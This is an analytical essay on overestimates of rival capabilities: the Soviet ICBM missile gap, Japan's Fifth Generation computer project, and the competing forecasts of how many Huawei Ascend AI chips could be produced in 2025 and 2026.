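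None of this was evidence of how many missiles the Soviet Union was making. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, was the most vocal source on that. He said on 5 February 1959 that "we have organized the mass production of intercontinental ballistic missiles". Two CIA analysts, Leonard Parkinson and Logan Potter, found in a once-secret history that CIA officials accepted the claim as fact in a paper that June. Bird and Bird reprint the history in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a collection on the missile gap. Khrushchev probably benefited from earlier Soviet honesty. When the analysts assessed the announcement of August 1957, which was true, they noted that such statements had "generally been based on actual performance or assured capability".

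Khrushchev's best-known boast can't have created the overestimate, because the highest estimate dates from December 1957, more than a year earlier. Soviet statements did slightly change the wording of one estimate, according to the CIA's *Recent National Intelligence Estimates on Soviet ICBM Capabilities* (1959). In November 1958 the agencies thought it "extremely unlikely" that the Soviet Union would have even a limited ICBM force that year. In December, after considering statements by Soviet officials, they changed this to "unlikely", although the year was almost over. The CIA (1958) had re-examined the evidence that November and called the Soviet ICBM threat to date "largely psychological in nature".

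### How the analysts arrived at 500 missiles

American intelligence analysts had not seen a deployed Soviet ICBM or found a factory making them, so in December 1957 they asked what Soviet industry could produce. They imagined a programme of 500 missiles, ten at each of 50 sites, and worked out what it would need. Factories might have to make more than 700 missiles to deliver 500, because testing, training and reserves would use up the rest. Production would start at six or seven a month and rise to about 40 a month over 10 to 14 months.

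A rough calculation from these assumptions comes close to the timetable in the estimate. If production rises steadily from 6.5 to 40 a month over a year, the factories make

12 × (6.5 + 40) / 2 = 279 missiles

in that year. The remaining 421 take 421 / 40 = 10.5 months at the full rate, so the whole programme takes nearly two years. The analysts wrote that the Soviet Union could have 100 missiles about a year after its first ten, and 500 after two years or at most three. That put the 500 somewhere between mid-1960 and mid-1962.

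The analysts also estimated that fifty trains, each carrying ten missiles and costing about $50 million, would cost $2.5 billion in all, and that fixed sites would cost between $2.2 billion and $3.5 billion. They judged both to be well within Soviet means.

They said they had no evidence of any such plan. In a footnote to their next full estimate, *Soviet Capabilities in Guided Missiles and Space Vehicles* (August 1958; published by the Office of the Historian), they explained that they had chosen the numbers 100 and 500 arbitrarily, to measure Soviet capacity. But in the same paragraph they wrote that Soviet planners intended to have a sizeable force as early as practicable, so a hurried reader could easily take 500 as a forecast.

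The journalist Fred Kaplan, in a chapter that Bird and Bird also reprint, suggests that the figure of 500 missiles came from the earlier "bomber gap". American attachés counted 28 new Bison bombers at a Moscow air display in 1955, and the Air Force assumed that the Soviet Union had about twice as many. The official estimate of 1956 projected 500 long-range bombers within a few years. CIA economists then concluded from the bombers' tail numbers that the factory made them in batches of five, not ten as the Air Force had assumed. According to Kaplan, the Air Force dropped its claim about bombers but applied the same figure of 500 to missiles. The estimates give no other origin for the figure, which is consistent with his account but doesn't prove it.

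### Too few tests and no launch sites

The analysts had expected the Soviet Union to make 20 to 50 test flights, at three or four a month, before the missile was ready. By August 1958 they had counted six. Thomas Lanphier, an executive at the company that made the American Atlas ICBM, correctly reasoned that the Soviet Union could not have 100 missiles ready by 1959 or 1960 after so few tests, but he concluded that the CIA must be missing tests. His former boss, Senator Stuart Symington, took the complaint to President Dwight Eisenhower. A committee looked for the missing tests and found none. The agencies took much longer to accept that the estimate was wrong.

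The intelligence agencies moved their forecast dates back in small steps. By August 1959 the Soviet Union had carried out 25 missile tests, fewer than the 30 to 40 that a panel of outside missile experts had expected. The panel concluded that the Soviet programme was proceeding at a deliberate pace and was not the crash programme the agencies had earlier suspected. From February 1960 the agencies tried to forecast the force that Soviet leaders intended to build. They also began to count missiles on launchers, since a missile in a warehouse is no immediate threat. Their projections for mid-1961 fell quickly as the date approached.

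| Date of estimate | CIA or majority | Air Force | Army and Navy |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 1960 | 140 to 200 | 185 | about 140 |
| August 1960 | 150 | 200 | 50 |
| June 1961 | 50 to 100 | at least 120 | "a few" |
| September 1961 | 10 to 25 | about 50 | 10 to 25 |
| Actual launchers | 4 | | |

The first row comes from the Office of the Historian's *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964*, and the second from the CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961). The services disagreed more about later years. The Office of the Historian's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965* shows that in August 1960 the CIA's director expected 400 launchers by mid-1963, the Air Force 700, and the Army and Navy 200. The actual number was 91.

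The new projections still depended heavily on assumptions about industry. Parkinson and Potter say that the low end of the February 1960 range assumed one missile factory and the high end two. The CIA's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (June 1961) estimated that a single large factory could have produced 200 to 300 missiles by then. Analysts had narrowed the search to a few plants but still could not say which, if any, was making ICBMs.

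Changing the method improved the estimates, but it also made Eisenhower's opponents suspicious, because the lower numbers were convenient in an election year. In 1959 the defence secretary had testified that the Soviet Union could soon have three times as many missiles as the United States. In January 1960 his successor said there was no gap, on the grounds that the agencies now estimated what the Soviets intended to do rather than what they could do. Senator Lyndon Johnson summoned Allen Dulles, the CIA's director, to explain why "the yardstick for measuring this threat was changed".

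The agencies had meanwhile failed to find any launch sites. In the spring of 1960 a working group reviewed about 95 suspected locations. It confirmed only the test range and classed four others as possible. Roland Inlow, a CIA analyst, estimated that a force of 500 missiles would need as many as 500,000 construction workers, who should have been hard to hide. But the Soviet authorities moved missile equipment at night and disguised the addresses of missile troops, and American aircraft had photographed only part of the country. In a 1968 paper included in the CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970), Howard Stoertz, who had worked on the estimates, wrote that the estimators had decided they could not treat the lack of firm evidence of deployment as a sign that none had occurred.

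The Army's intelligence chief objected to this in a footnote to the August 1960 estimate. He thought much of the evidence was negative, and that rejecting it as insufficient led to "unrealistic over-estimation". An illustrative calculation supports him. Suppose the Soviet Union had 160 launchers at 20 scattered sites, photographs covered a fifth of the likely areas, and analysts recognised every site they saw. The chance of missing all 20 would be 0.8²⁰, or about 1%. If there were only two sites, the chance of missing both would be 0.8², or 64%. Real sites might have been clustered or hard to recognise, so a large force could have escaped notice more easily than this. Still, an unsuccessful search is much stronger evidence against a large force than against a small one, and it should have brought down the highest projections first.

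### Satellites, a spy and the September estimate

The U-2, a high-altitude spy plane, photographed the Soviet ICBM test range in August 1957. U-2 flights never covered most of the areas where the missiles might be, partly because Eisenhower stopped flights over the Soviet Union for 16 months at the height of the controversy. On 1 May 1960 the Soviets shot down a U-2 whose targets included Plesetsk and Yur'ya, both of which turned out to have ICBM complexes.

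That August the United States recovered the first film from Corona, its secret photographic satellite programme, on the fourteenth attempt. The pictures were much coarser than the U-2's, but the mission produced more usable photography of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 flights together. A second successful mission in December photographed an ICBM site. By September 1961 the agencies believed they had good coverage of more than half of the most likely deployment areas, and many suspected sites had turned out to be empty.

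In the spring of 1961 the CIA also began meeting Oleg Penkovsky, a colonel in Soviet military intelligence. He told his handlers that the missile gap was a hoax and that Khrushchev wanted to give the impression of a huge ICBM programme that hardly existed. The CIA would not revise the estimate on his word alone. But he was right, and Khrushchev's claim was a bluff by the definition used here.

Evidence from the test range showed why the force was so small. The first Soviet ICBM was about twice as bulky as the American Atlas. It used liquid oxygen, which crews could not keep in the missile for long, and each missile needed at least five large rail tank cars of propellant. In early 1961 the Soviets began testing smaller successors. American analysts concluded that in about 1958 Soviet leaders had decided to deploy only a few of the first type and wait for the next. The outside experts had correctly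 estimated the first missile's weight in 1959, yet they never doubted that the Soviets would deploy it. Lord Cherwell had been wrong to argue in 1943 that Germany would not build such an unwieldy rocket, but a similar argument about the first Soviet ICBM would have been nearly right.

The new estimate of 21 September 1961, *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (Office of the Historian, 1961), lowered the count of current Soviet launchers to between 10 and 25, which was still too high. But the analysts projected 75 to 125 launchers for mid-1963, a range that included the actual figure of 91. The Air Force dissented and predicted 250.

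### Explaining the overestimate

Khrushchev's deception worked partly because it matched what American analysts already expected. When the Soviet Union cut back its bomber programme, they assumed it was putting the effort into ICBMs, so they took the failure of their prediction about bombers as support for a similar prediction about missiles.

The services' budgets help explain why their estimates differed. A large Soviet missile force would justify more bombers and missiles for the Air Force, while the Army and Navy competed with it for money and gave lower estimates. But budgets explain much less of the error that everyone shared. In 1957 all the agencies accepted the timetable for 500 missiles, and in February 1960 even the Army and Navy expected about 140 launchers by mid-1961.

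The Army and Navy's later, lower figures were the most accurate, but few people in the CIA or the Air Force took them seriously. Kaplan says this was partly because of the obvious budgetary motive and partly because the head of naval intelligence had refused for years to believe that the Soviets had tested an atomic bomb. His colleagues had good reason to discount his judgment of Soviet science, but less reason to ignore the Army's argument about negative evidence, which anyone could have checked.

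Electoral politics mostly affected what the public believed. Symington, Johnson and John Kennedy all wanted the presidency in 1960, and the charge that Eisenhower had let the country fall behind was useful to them. They may have been sincere, because Symington and most other Democrats heard only the Air Force's estimates and did not know about the U-2. Eisenhower had asked an aide what had happened to the bomber gap, and the answer made him more sceptical of the missile gap. He could not explain his confidence in public without revealing secret sources. The official projections fell during the campaign, so it is hard to argue that politicians had pushed them up. The hostile reception in the Senate may have made the analysts slower to lower them.

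Overcorrection after earlier surprises seems to explain more, at least in the case of Sputnik. After four launches, the agencies made their estimate of the first operational date about two years earlier. In his review, Stoertz listed Sputnik as an influence on the estimators, along with Khrushchev's statements and fear for the safety of American bomber bases. He did not list the 1949 atomic test, so its influence is plausible but undocumented. British analysts had much the same raw intelligence and estimated the Soviet ICBM force more accurately, which suggests that American assumptions caused much of the error. But the British did worse on medium-range missiles, so they were not simply better estimators.

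American analysts were right that Soviet factories could make ballistic missiles in quantity. By September 1961 the Soviet Union had an estimated 250 to 300 launchers for medium-range missiles, most of them within range of Europe, and the agencies' estimates of that force had been about right. But they wrongly assumed that Soviet leaders would use that manufacturing capacity to build their first ICBM as fast as possible.

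### The costs of the bluff and of exposing it

After the Soviet successes of 1957, the United States started or accelerated about a dozen strategic weapons programmes at once. Gresham writes that the commander of the US bomber force wanted about 10,000 Minuteman ICBMs, ten times as many as the country eventually built. Belief in a missile gap contributed to the build-up but can't fully explain it, because Kennedy's government kept building after September 1961, when it knew the United States was ahead. Some of the response also made sense under uncertainty. Dispersing bombers and keeping some in the air made a surprise attack less attractive, whether the Soviet Union had 20 missiles or 200.

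The bluff served Khrushchev badly. It gave him a few years of exaggerated prestige, but his first attempt to force the West to accept his terms over Berlin, in 1958 and 1959, failed. It also encouraged the United States to build the missiles that he lacked. Soviet leaders kept competing despite the American build-up. In the CIA's *Soviet Strategic Force Development*, historians found that estimates in the 1960s failed to recognise how much those leaders would sacrifice to match or exceed the American force.

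Kennedy's officials had to decide whether to reveal what they knew. According to Weapons and Warfare, the news might seem threatening, provoke a surge of Soviet activity and show Moscow how good American intelligence had become. The news leaked almost at once. On 25 September 1961 the columnist Joseph Alsop, who had done much to promote the idea of a missile gap, reported that the maximum estimate of Soviet missiles was now well under 50. On 21 October the deputy defence secretary, Roswell Gilpatric, said in a speech that American nuclear forces were stronger than Soviet ones.

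In 1962 Khrushchev secretly sent medium-range missiles to Cuba, which led to the most dangerous confrontation of the Cold War. Some historians argue that he did this partly because his bluff had been exposed. He had few ICBMs but many shorter-range missiles, and moving some of the shorter-range ones to Cuba was a quick way to threaten the United States. Others give more weight to his stated purpose of defending Cuba, which American-backed exiles had invaded in April 1961, or to his anger about American missiles in Turkey.

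The argument that exposure led Khrushchev to put missiles in Cuba is also hard to separate from the argument that weakness did. He knew how few ICBMs he had, so he would have had a military reason to send the missiles even if Washington had still believed his claims. In the autumn of 1961 he learned that the Americans also knew how few he had, and that he could no longer bluff to make up for the shortage.

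## Japan's Fifth Generation computer project, 1981 to 1992

In October 1981 the Japanese government announced at an international conference that it would spend ten years developing a new kind of computer for artificial intelligence. The planners published their targets, invited foreign researchers to take part and eventually gave their software away, but many people abroad still overestimated the project. Within a few years the United States, Britain and the European Community had all started programmes in response.

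### The plan and the bet on logic

The Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI), which had helped build Japan's steel and car industries, ran the project. Japan had caught up with Western computer makers largely by following their designs, and MITI wanted to show that the country could also create new technology. A committee held well over a hundred meetings between 1979 and 1981 to choose the technical goals. In 1982 MITI and the main Japanese computer companies set up the Institute for New Generation Computer Technology (ICOT) in Tokyo. Kazuhiro Fuchi, who had conceived the project, borrowed about 40 researchers, all under 35, from the companies for three years each.

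The official targets appear in a summary by Koichi Furukawa, who had worked on the project, which Kahaner (1993) reproduced in *Fifth Generation Computer System (FGCS) summary*. ICOT was to build a prototype with 1,000 processors working in parallel, able to make between 100 million and 1 billion logical inferences a second. An inference is one step of reasoning, and contemporary accounts equated it with 100 to 1,000 ordinary computer instructions. The target therefore came to at least

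100 million × 100 = 10 billion instructions a second.

According to a 1983 American plan, existing logic machines performed about 10,000 inferences a second, so ICOT was aiming for machines at least 10,000 times faster.

The project also had targets for what the computers would do. Charts attached to the Intelligence Community Staff's *Supercomputers* (1983), a memo to American intelligence agencies, reproduce some of the targets reported in the computer press. One was a translation system with a vocabulary of 100,000 words. It would get 90% of a text right, leave the rest to people, and cost at most 30% as much as human translation. Another was a set of programs that would give expert advice on tasks such as medical diagnosis, each using 10,000 rules or more.

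The project cost about ¥54 billion over eleven years, or $417 million by the conversion in Ishikawa's *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (1993). That was modest for an attempt to take the lead in computing. IBM spent about $1.5 billion on research and development in 1982 alone.

ICOT's main technical bet was on logic programming. Instead of listing steps for the computer to carry out, as in an ordinary program, the programmer lists facts and rules, and the computer works out how to use them to answer a question. In Prolog, a logic language that French researchers developed in the early 1970s, a programmer might enter the facts that Anna is a parent of Ben and that Ben is a parent of Carla. The programmer then adds the rule that X is a grandparent of Z if X is a parent of some Y and Y is a parent of Z. If a user asks for Carla's grandparent, the system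 tries Anna as X and Ben as Y, confirms that Ben is a parent of Carla, and answers "Anna". Thousands of facts and rules allow many possible chains of reasoning, which different processors could in principle explore at the same time. If this worked, adding processors would let the computer reason faster.

### The alarm abroad

The best-known warning came from Edward Feigenbaum, an American computer scientist who had pioneered expert systems, programs that apply a specialist's knowledge as rules. In 1983 he and the science writer Pamela McCorduck published *The Fifth Generation*. They predicted that Japan would largely meet its goals, and that the United States would fall behind in computing unless it organised a similar effort. Lehmann-Haupt (1983), reviewing the book for the New York Times, wrote that it "points with a trembling finger" at Japan's commitment.

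Feigenbaum also told a congressional committee that reasoning machines were "the manifest destiny of computing". He suggested that the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the American military, could lead a response. DARPA had long paid for his research, so he stood to gain if Congress believed him, though he may have been sincere.

The warning was plausible because Japanese companies had recently overtaken American ones in memory chips. *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002), a history of DARPA's response, reports that this success led many Americans to think Japan could do the same in AI. The success was weak evidence for that, because Japanese companies had learned to make an existing product very well, whereas nobody had yet built a computer that could reason broadly.

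John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, made a more careful forecast in his *Review of Feigenbaum and McCorduck* (1983) for the magazine *Reason*. He thought building parallel machines for logic programming was straightforward engineering and would almost certainly succeed. But he doubted that ten years would be enough to shift computing towards the intelligent use of knowledge, because some of the goals, such as common-sense reasoning, needed scientific discoveries that nobody could schedule. When he visited ICOT and asked who was working on common sense, the answer was "no-one".

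The American government was divided at first. A White House committee met in January 1983 to discuss supercomputers and reached no agreement. The official who reported on the meeting to the intelligence agencies saw no strong commitment to a "concentrated reaction" to the Japanese project. The CIA wrote an assessment of Japan's prospects but withheld those pages when it released the correspondence in 2010.

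### The programmes that followed

Robert Kahn, who ran DARPA's computing office, had been asking for a large increase in research money since 1981. In a September 1982 proposal, he justified the increase by citing competition with Japan, which he said planned to spend five times as much as the United States on general-purpose AI technology. But Kahn and DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, had visited Japan and come back believing the Japanese were far behind and had chosen the wrong technical path. Cooper still used the threat to win over Congress. "We trundled out the Japanese as the arch-enemies," he later told Roland and Shiman.

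Cooper was speaking about a decade later, when the project's outcome was known, and he may have remembered himself as more sceptical than he was. His superior at the Pentagon, Richard DeLauer, was worried, and so was Michael Dertouzos, who directed the computer science laboratory at MIT. If Cooper's account is right, better intelligence about ICOT would not have corrected the overestimate in Congress, because the officials who had looked most closely already doubted the threat and had a budgetary reason not to say so. In April 1983 Anthony Battista, a senior congressional aide, complained to Cooper that DARPA seemed indifferent to Japan, and recommended giving the agency substantially more than the $50 million it wanted for the first year.

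The published plan, DARPA's *Strategic Computing* (1983), estimated the cost at about $600 million over five years. Its summary gives military reasons, such as the need for computers that could adapt to an enemy's unexpected moves, and does not mention Japan. DARPA proposed to develop a driverless vehicle, an electronic assistant for pilots and a system to help command an aircraft carrier's battle group. An earlier draft by Kahn had set a target of 100 million inferences a second by 1990, the low end of ICOT's range. DARPA eventually spent about $1 billion on the programme over ten years, more than twice what the Japanese project cost.

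American companies responded by forming a research consortium, the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC). It grew out of a meeting of industry leaders called in early 1982 by William Norris, the chairman of the computer maker Control Data. Norris considered Japan's policy of targeting particular industries for growth unfair, and had also proposed barring Japanese graduate students from American universities. Multinational Monitor (1984) put MCC's projected budget at $50 million to $100 million a year. MCC actually spent less, about $300 million over its first eight years. Congress helped by reducing the damages that companies in such consortia could face under antitrust law.

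*Project START*, an article in a computing journal, lists MCC with Britain's Alvey programme and Europe's ESPRIT as answers to "Japan's challenge". Japan had invited Britain to join the project, and a delegation of British officials, academics and business people attended the 1981 conference, but Britain instead set up Alvey, which funded computing research from 1984 to 1990. ESPRIT, the European Strategic Programme on Research in Information Technology, funded similar work for the European Community. Three European computer companies opened a joint laboratory in Munich, and Sweden founded a national institute of computer science in 1985, partly in response to ICOT.

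### What ICOT delivered

By 1992 ICOT had built much of the hardware it had planned, but not the applications that had attracted so much attention.

| Target | Result |
|---|---|
| 1,000 processors in a prototype | About 1,000 in total, across several machines |
| 100 million to 1 billion inferences a second | Perhaps 200 million (a rough estimate, explained below) |
| Translation with a 100,000-word vocabulary | Not among the achievements ICOT listed |
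| Expert advisers with 10,000 rules or more | Trial systems, including one for legal reasoning |

The estimate of speed comes from a forecast in Furukawa's summary. He expected a circuit board in about the year 2000 to make 20 million inferences a second, 100 times as many as a board in ICOT's parallel machines. Each of those boards held one processor, which implies about 200,000 inferences a second per processor. A thousand of them could therefore make

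1,000 × 200,000 = 200 million inferences a second

if they all worked at full speed. This is within the target range, though well below the top of it.

Ordinary computers had improved much faster than ICOT's machines. In November 1993 ICOT released a version of its programming language for standard computers. *General Report of the FGCS Follow-on Project* (Uchida, 1994) reports that this version made 3.7 million inferences a second on a commercial American DEC computer. At that speed, about 54 ordinary processors could match ICOT's thousand. The comparison is rough, because both figures ignore the time processors lose communicating with each other. Companies sold general-purpose processors in large numbers and could afford to keep improving them, while ICOT's special processors had very few users.

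ICOT's software had few users for the same reason. The major programs ran only on ICOT's own machines, and Uchida, who worked at the institute, called this an obvious obstacle to spreading the technology. A MITI committee rated the results highly as research but found them too far from the market's needs for companies to sell within a few years. The project's annual budget fell from ¥7.2 billion in 1991 to ¥1.3 billion in 1993, when a smaller follow-on project began moving the software to standard computers.

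Logic programming was also harder to combine with parallel processing than the planners had hoped. Prolog could not coordinate many processes running at once, so ICOT replaced it with a language called KL1. When several rules might apply, KL1 tests a condition attached to each, commits to one whose condition holds and drops the others. Suppose one rule looks for a grandparent through the mother and another through the father. If the first rule fails, Prolog can go back and try the second. KL1 cannot do this once it has committed to the first, so the programmer has to write that search separately. The change gave up part of what had made logic programming attractive, though Furukawa considered the design behind KL1 the project's most important achievement.

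Hewitt (2009), in *Inconsistency Robustness in Logic Programs*, is harsher. He says that ICOT had difficulty with concurrency, and that its compilers, which translate code into machine instructions, performed far worse than technology originally developed for an older language, Simula. Hewitt was not a neutral judge, because he had long favoured a rival approach to parallel computing, but the MITI committee's verdict and the speed of the DEC machine support his view that the technology was uncompetitive.

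The project's defenders emphasise the people it trained. The New York Times' *'Fifth Generation' Became Japan's Lost Generation* (1992) credited it with training hundreds, perhaps thousands, of engineers in advanced computer science. About 30 researchers from the project moved to major universities between 1991 and 1993. *Fifty Years of Prolog and Beyond* (2022) adds that the project developed expertise in fields where Japan had done little, and led to significant research on parallel logic languages.

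Some of the software also worked well. The speed of ICOT's theorem prover, a program that searches for mathematical proofs, rose almost in proportion to the number of processors, which was impressive because such searches branch unpredictably and are hard to divide evenly. The prover later solved some open problems in a branch of algebra. By late 1994, more than 2,100 people had downloaded ICOT's free software.

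Foreign scientists who evaluated the project in 1992 were often generous. Bibel's *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project* (1992) praised the "enormous gains" from parallelism. Treleaven's *Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project* called the original plan the most valuable part, because it gathered expert knowledge from around the world and passed it to Japanese industry. Tick's *ICOT Evaluation Report* (1992) found that most foreign researchers considered the vision a success and the lack of commercially competitive hardware the main failure. Tick had spent a year at ICOT on an American grant, and evaluators like him knew the work well but were also judging colleagues.

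### What outsiders misjudged

Feigenbaum and McCorduck were roughly right about the engineering. As McCarthy had expected, ICOT built parallel machines with about as many processors as it had planned. The bigger errors were about what such machines could do and how much they would matter.

Many outsiders, including DARPA's leaders, mistakenly thought that faster inference would soon lead to general machine intelligence. Cooper doubted Japan's method, but he told Congress that his own programme would build the computers that could finally realise the potential of AI. The programme produced some notable advances in computing but never achieved the promised machine intelligence. Even if Cooper was right that ICOT was on the wrong path, he misjudged how close anyone was to that goal.

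The alarm also depended on the assumption that whoever built the best inference machine would dominate the computer industry. Even if ICOT had reached a billion inferences a second in 1992, customers would have had little use for a machine that could not run their existing software, and ordinary processors were catching up. Frederick Brooks, who had led software development for IBM's most important computers, nearly anticipated this in 1984. Dissenting from a Pentagon advisory report, he recommended that the military promote powerful microcomputers, which commercial demand was already improving.

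ICOT's researchers did not know whether their approach would lead to intelligent machines or whether anyone would buy them, so more openness from Japan would not have settled either question. The problem was therefore not secrecy of the kind Fearon described. Unlike Khrushchev, the Japanese announced an ambitious goal that many of them apparently believed they could reach, and foreigners treated it as a forecast.

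The false alarm wasted fairly little money, because much of the spending went to research that was useful whatever Japan achieved. DARPA moved the parts of its programme that worked into a new effort on high-performance computing. More than 173 research consortia registered with the American government between 1984 and 1991, after Congress relaxed the antitrust rules. The main loss may have been researchers' time. Brooks feared "wasting a generation of our brightest young scientists" on problems that were not ready to be solved. McCarthy had suggested letting researchers propose their own goals and funding the best proposals, because nobody could predict which work would matter.

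## Huawei's AI chips, 2023 to 2026

On 29 August 2023 the Chinese company Huawei launched a phone, the Mate 60 Pro, with a processor that American export controls had aimed to prevent. Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary in charge of those controls, was visiting China at the time. The phone raised the question of how many advanced chips China could produce. This matters most for Huawei's Ascend chips, the main Chinese alternative to the American company Nvidia's chips for training and running AI models. In June 2025 an American official said that Huawei could make only 200,000 Ascends that year. By December, White House officials reportedly expected it to make a few million in 2026.

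### The processor in the phone

Chipmakers print circuits on round silicon wafers, then cut the wafers into small rectangles called dies, each holding one circuit. They name each generation of the technology, or process node, in nanometres (nm). The number no longer measures any particular part, but a lower number means that more transistors fit into the same area. According to *In Chip Race, China Gives Huawei the Steering Wheel*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, the first Trump administration wanted US export controls to keep Huawei and SMIC, China's most advanced chip manufacturer, from making anything more advanced than 10 nm. In October 2022 the Biden administration went further and tried to push Chinese factories back to technology older than 14 nm by cutting off equipment, spare parts and advice.

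TechInsights, a Canadian company that takes electronics apart, examined the phone's processor and found that SMIC had made it. The transistors and finest wires were closer together than in SMIC's 14 nm chips but farther apart than in 5 nm chips, so the analysts concluded it was a 7 nm chip. SMIC had made it without extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print very fine patterns with very short-wavelength light. Only the Dutch company ASML sells complete EUV machines, and the Dutch government had kept them out of China. SMIC used older deep-ultraviolet machines, which can produce similar patterns if the factory exposes each wafer several times.

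The trade journalist van Gerven, in *US finds no evidence that China can manufacture 7nm at scale*, thought nobody should have been surprised. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC had mass-produced 7 nm chips without EUV by 2018, and by July 2022 SMIC was selling simpler 7 nm chips for mining cryptocurrency. The American rules of 2020 also suited their purpose poorly. Apart from EUV machines, they mostly blocked equipment "uniquely required" for chips of 10 nm and below, but a factory can sometimes reuse more than 90% of its 14 nm equipment for more advanced chips.

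Raimondo told the U.S. House of Representatives on 19 September that the phone had upset her. The only good news, she said, was that "we don't have any evidence that they can manufacture seven nanometer at scale". CSIS's *Contextualizing the National Security Concerns over China’s Domestically Produced High-End Chip* took this as confirmation that the controls had limited Chinese production. The confirmation was weak, because three weeks after the launch there had been little time to collect evidence either way. By April 2024 Raimondo was saying that the chip showed the controls were working, because it was years behind American ones (Manners, 2024, *Huawei Mate 60 Pro processor made on SMIC 7nm N+2 process*). She was right about the lag, but the controls had been intended to stop SMIC from making the chip at all.

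### From one chip to a supply of chips

The phone was excellent evidence that SMIC could make a 7 nm chip, because anyone could buy one and cut open its processor. It was much weaker evidence of how many of these chips SMIC could make, which depends on how many wafers the factory processes, how many dies fit on each wafer, and the yield (the share of dies that work).

CSIS's industry sources put SMIC's capacity on its most advanced lines at 35,000 wafers a month, with about a third of it going to 7 nm chips and a yield of roughly 50%. CSIS assumed that 550 phone processors fit on a wafer. Together these figures give

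35,000 × 1/3 × 12 × 550 × 0.5 = 38.5 million processors a year.

Anonymous sources, who may have been wrong, said Huawei expected to sell about 20 million phones with the new processor in 2023 and up to 60 million in 2024. If they were roughly right, SMIC was already making phone chips at scale when Raimondo testified.

AI chips are harder to make because they are much bigger. Defects fall more or less at random, so a large die is more likely to contain one. If a wafer has D defects per square millimetre, and any defect ruins a die of area A, then

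yield = e^(−D × A).

The research institute Epoch AI gives the example of a 137 mm² phone die with a 70% yield. At the same defect density, an 800 mm² die would have a 12% yield.

This makes reports of low yields easy to misread. In 2024 Asia Financial reported that four out of five Ascend 910B chips were defective. The Ascend's die measures about 665 mm². At the defect density that gives it a 20% yield, a die the size of the Mate 60 Pro's processor (107 mm²) would have a yield of about 77%. So a process that reportedly produced few working AI chips could have been working well for phone chips. The formula also somewhat underestimates yields for large dies, because designers can let a chip work with a faulty part switched off.

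Suppose SMIC starts 5,000 wafers a month for the Ascend 910C, Huawei's best AI chip in 2025, which joins two of these large dies. A standard wafer is 300 mm across and has room for about 80 of them, after allowing for waste at the round edge. In a year the factory prints

5,000 × 12 × 80 = 4.8 million dies.

The number of finished chips then depends on the yield.

| Yield | Working dies | Ascend 910Cs |
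|---|---|---|
| 20% | 960,000 | 480,000 |
| 35% | 1.68 million | 840,000 |
| 50% | 2.4 million | 1.2 million |
| 70% | 3.36 million | 1.68 million |

An analyst who knew how many wafers SMIC had started, but assumed a yield of 20% when it was 50%, would underestimate output by a factor of 2.5. Timing adds to the uncertainty. Tom's Hardware cites an estimate that SMIC and its partners need about eight months to turn a new wafer into a packaged Ascend, compared with about three at TSMC. At that pace, a wafer started in May becomes a chip the following January and counts towards the next year's output.

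### Estimates for 2025 and 2026

Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at the Commerce Department, gave the figure of 200,000. Bloomberg Law's *US Says Export Controls to Keep Huawei AI Output Limited in 2025* (2025) reports that he also warned Congress against "a false sense of security", because China was catching up quickly. Three months later, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) at SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry consultancy, thought 200,000 was far too low and estimated in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* that Huawei would ship 805,000 Ascends in 2025.

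The two estimates may have covered different things. Huawei had obtained more than 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC, in violation of export controls. These dies belong in an estimate of how many Ascends Chinese developers would receive, but not in an estimate of what China could make by itself.

Analysts also disagree about how many dies SMIC was making. Patel and colleagues thought it could supply enough dies in 2025 for a million 910Cs and almost half a million 910Bs. Chris McGuire, a former official who helped design the American controls, suspected that SMIC had made few or even none of the 910C's dies. He pointed out in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that the chips Huawei planned for 2026 were less powerful than the 910C, which might mean that Chinese factories could not make the 910C in quantity. In October 2025 TechInsights reported finding TSMC dies and South Korean memory in the 910C.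 This supports McGuire's suspicion, though a teardown can't show where the dies in other chips came from.

Memory was a tighter limit than dies, according to Patel and colleagues. An AI chip normally needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory dies that sit beside the processor and supply it with data quickly. Chinese buyers had stockpiled about 13 million foreign stacks. Samsung delivered 7 million of them in December 2024 alone, between the announcement of American controls on HBM and their enforcement. A 910C uses eight stacks, so the stockpile was enough for

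13 million / 8 = 1.6 million chips.

Patel and colleagues expected the foreign stacks to run out by the end of 2025. They thought the Chinese manufacturer CXMT would make only about 2 million stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 of Huawei's 910C chips. They predicted that without smuggling, Huawei's output would fall in 2026.

Epoch AI instead estimates that output will almost double, from 800,000 in 2025 to 1.5 million in 2026. It expects only 240,000 of the 2026 chips to use Chinese HBM, close to what Patel and colleagues forecast. Another 430,000 are 910Cs that use foreign memory left over from 2025, and 80,000 use newly smuggled memory. The remaining 750,000 are a new model, the Ascend 950PR, which probably does not use HBM. Patel and colleagues had considered slower memory and dismissed it as unsuitable for leading AI models. Huawei found a use for it by designing the 950PR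 to process prompts, which requires less memory speed than generating answers. The analysts had identified the bottleneck correctly but underestimated how far Huawei could work around it, much as British rocket experts in 1943 had not allowed for a different fuel.

Epoch AI's total matches a Wall Street Journal report that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million Ascends in 2026. The match is weaker confirmation than it appears, because half of the total, the 750,000 950PRs, also comes from a press report of Huawei's plans. The smuggling estimate is even less certain. Epoch AI looked for unusually high revenue at two Samsung distributors, assumed the excess came from smuggled memory sold at $15 a gigabyte, and assigned 80% of it to Huawei.

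| Estimator | Date | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kessler, Commerce Department | June 2025 | 200,000 | |
| Patel and colleagues | September 2025 | 805,000 | about 300,000 without smuggling |
| Huawei's reported plan | September 2025 | about 300,000 910Cs | 600,000 910Cs |
| Nvidia's report to the government | 2025 | 1 million | |
| White House officials | December 2025 | | "a few million" 910Cs |
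| McGuire, median case | December 2025 | 400,000 | 1 million |
| McGuire, high case | December 2025 | 800,000 | 2 million |
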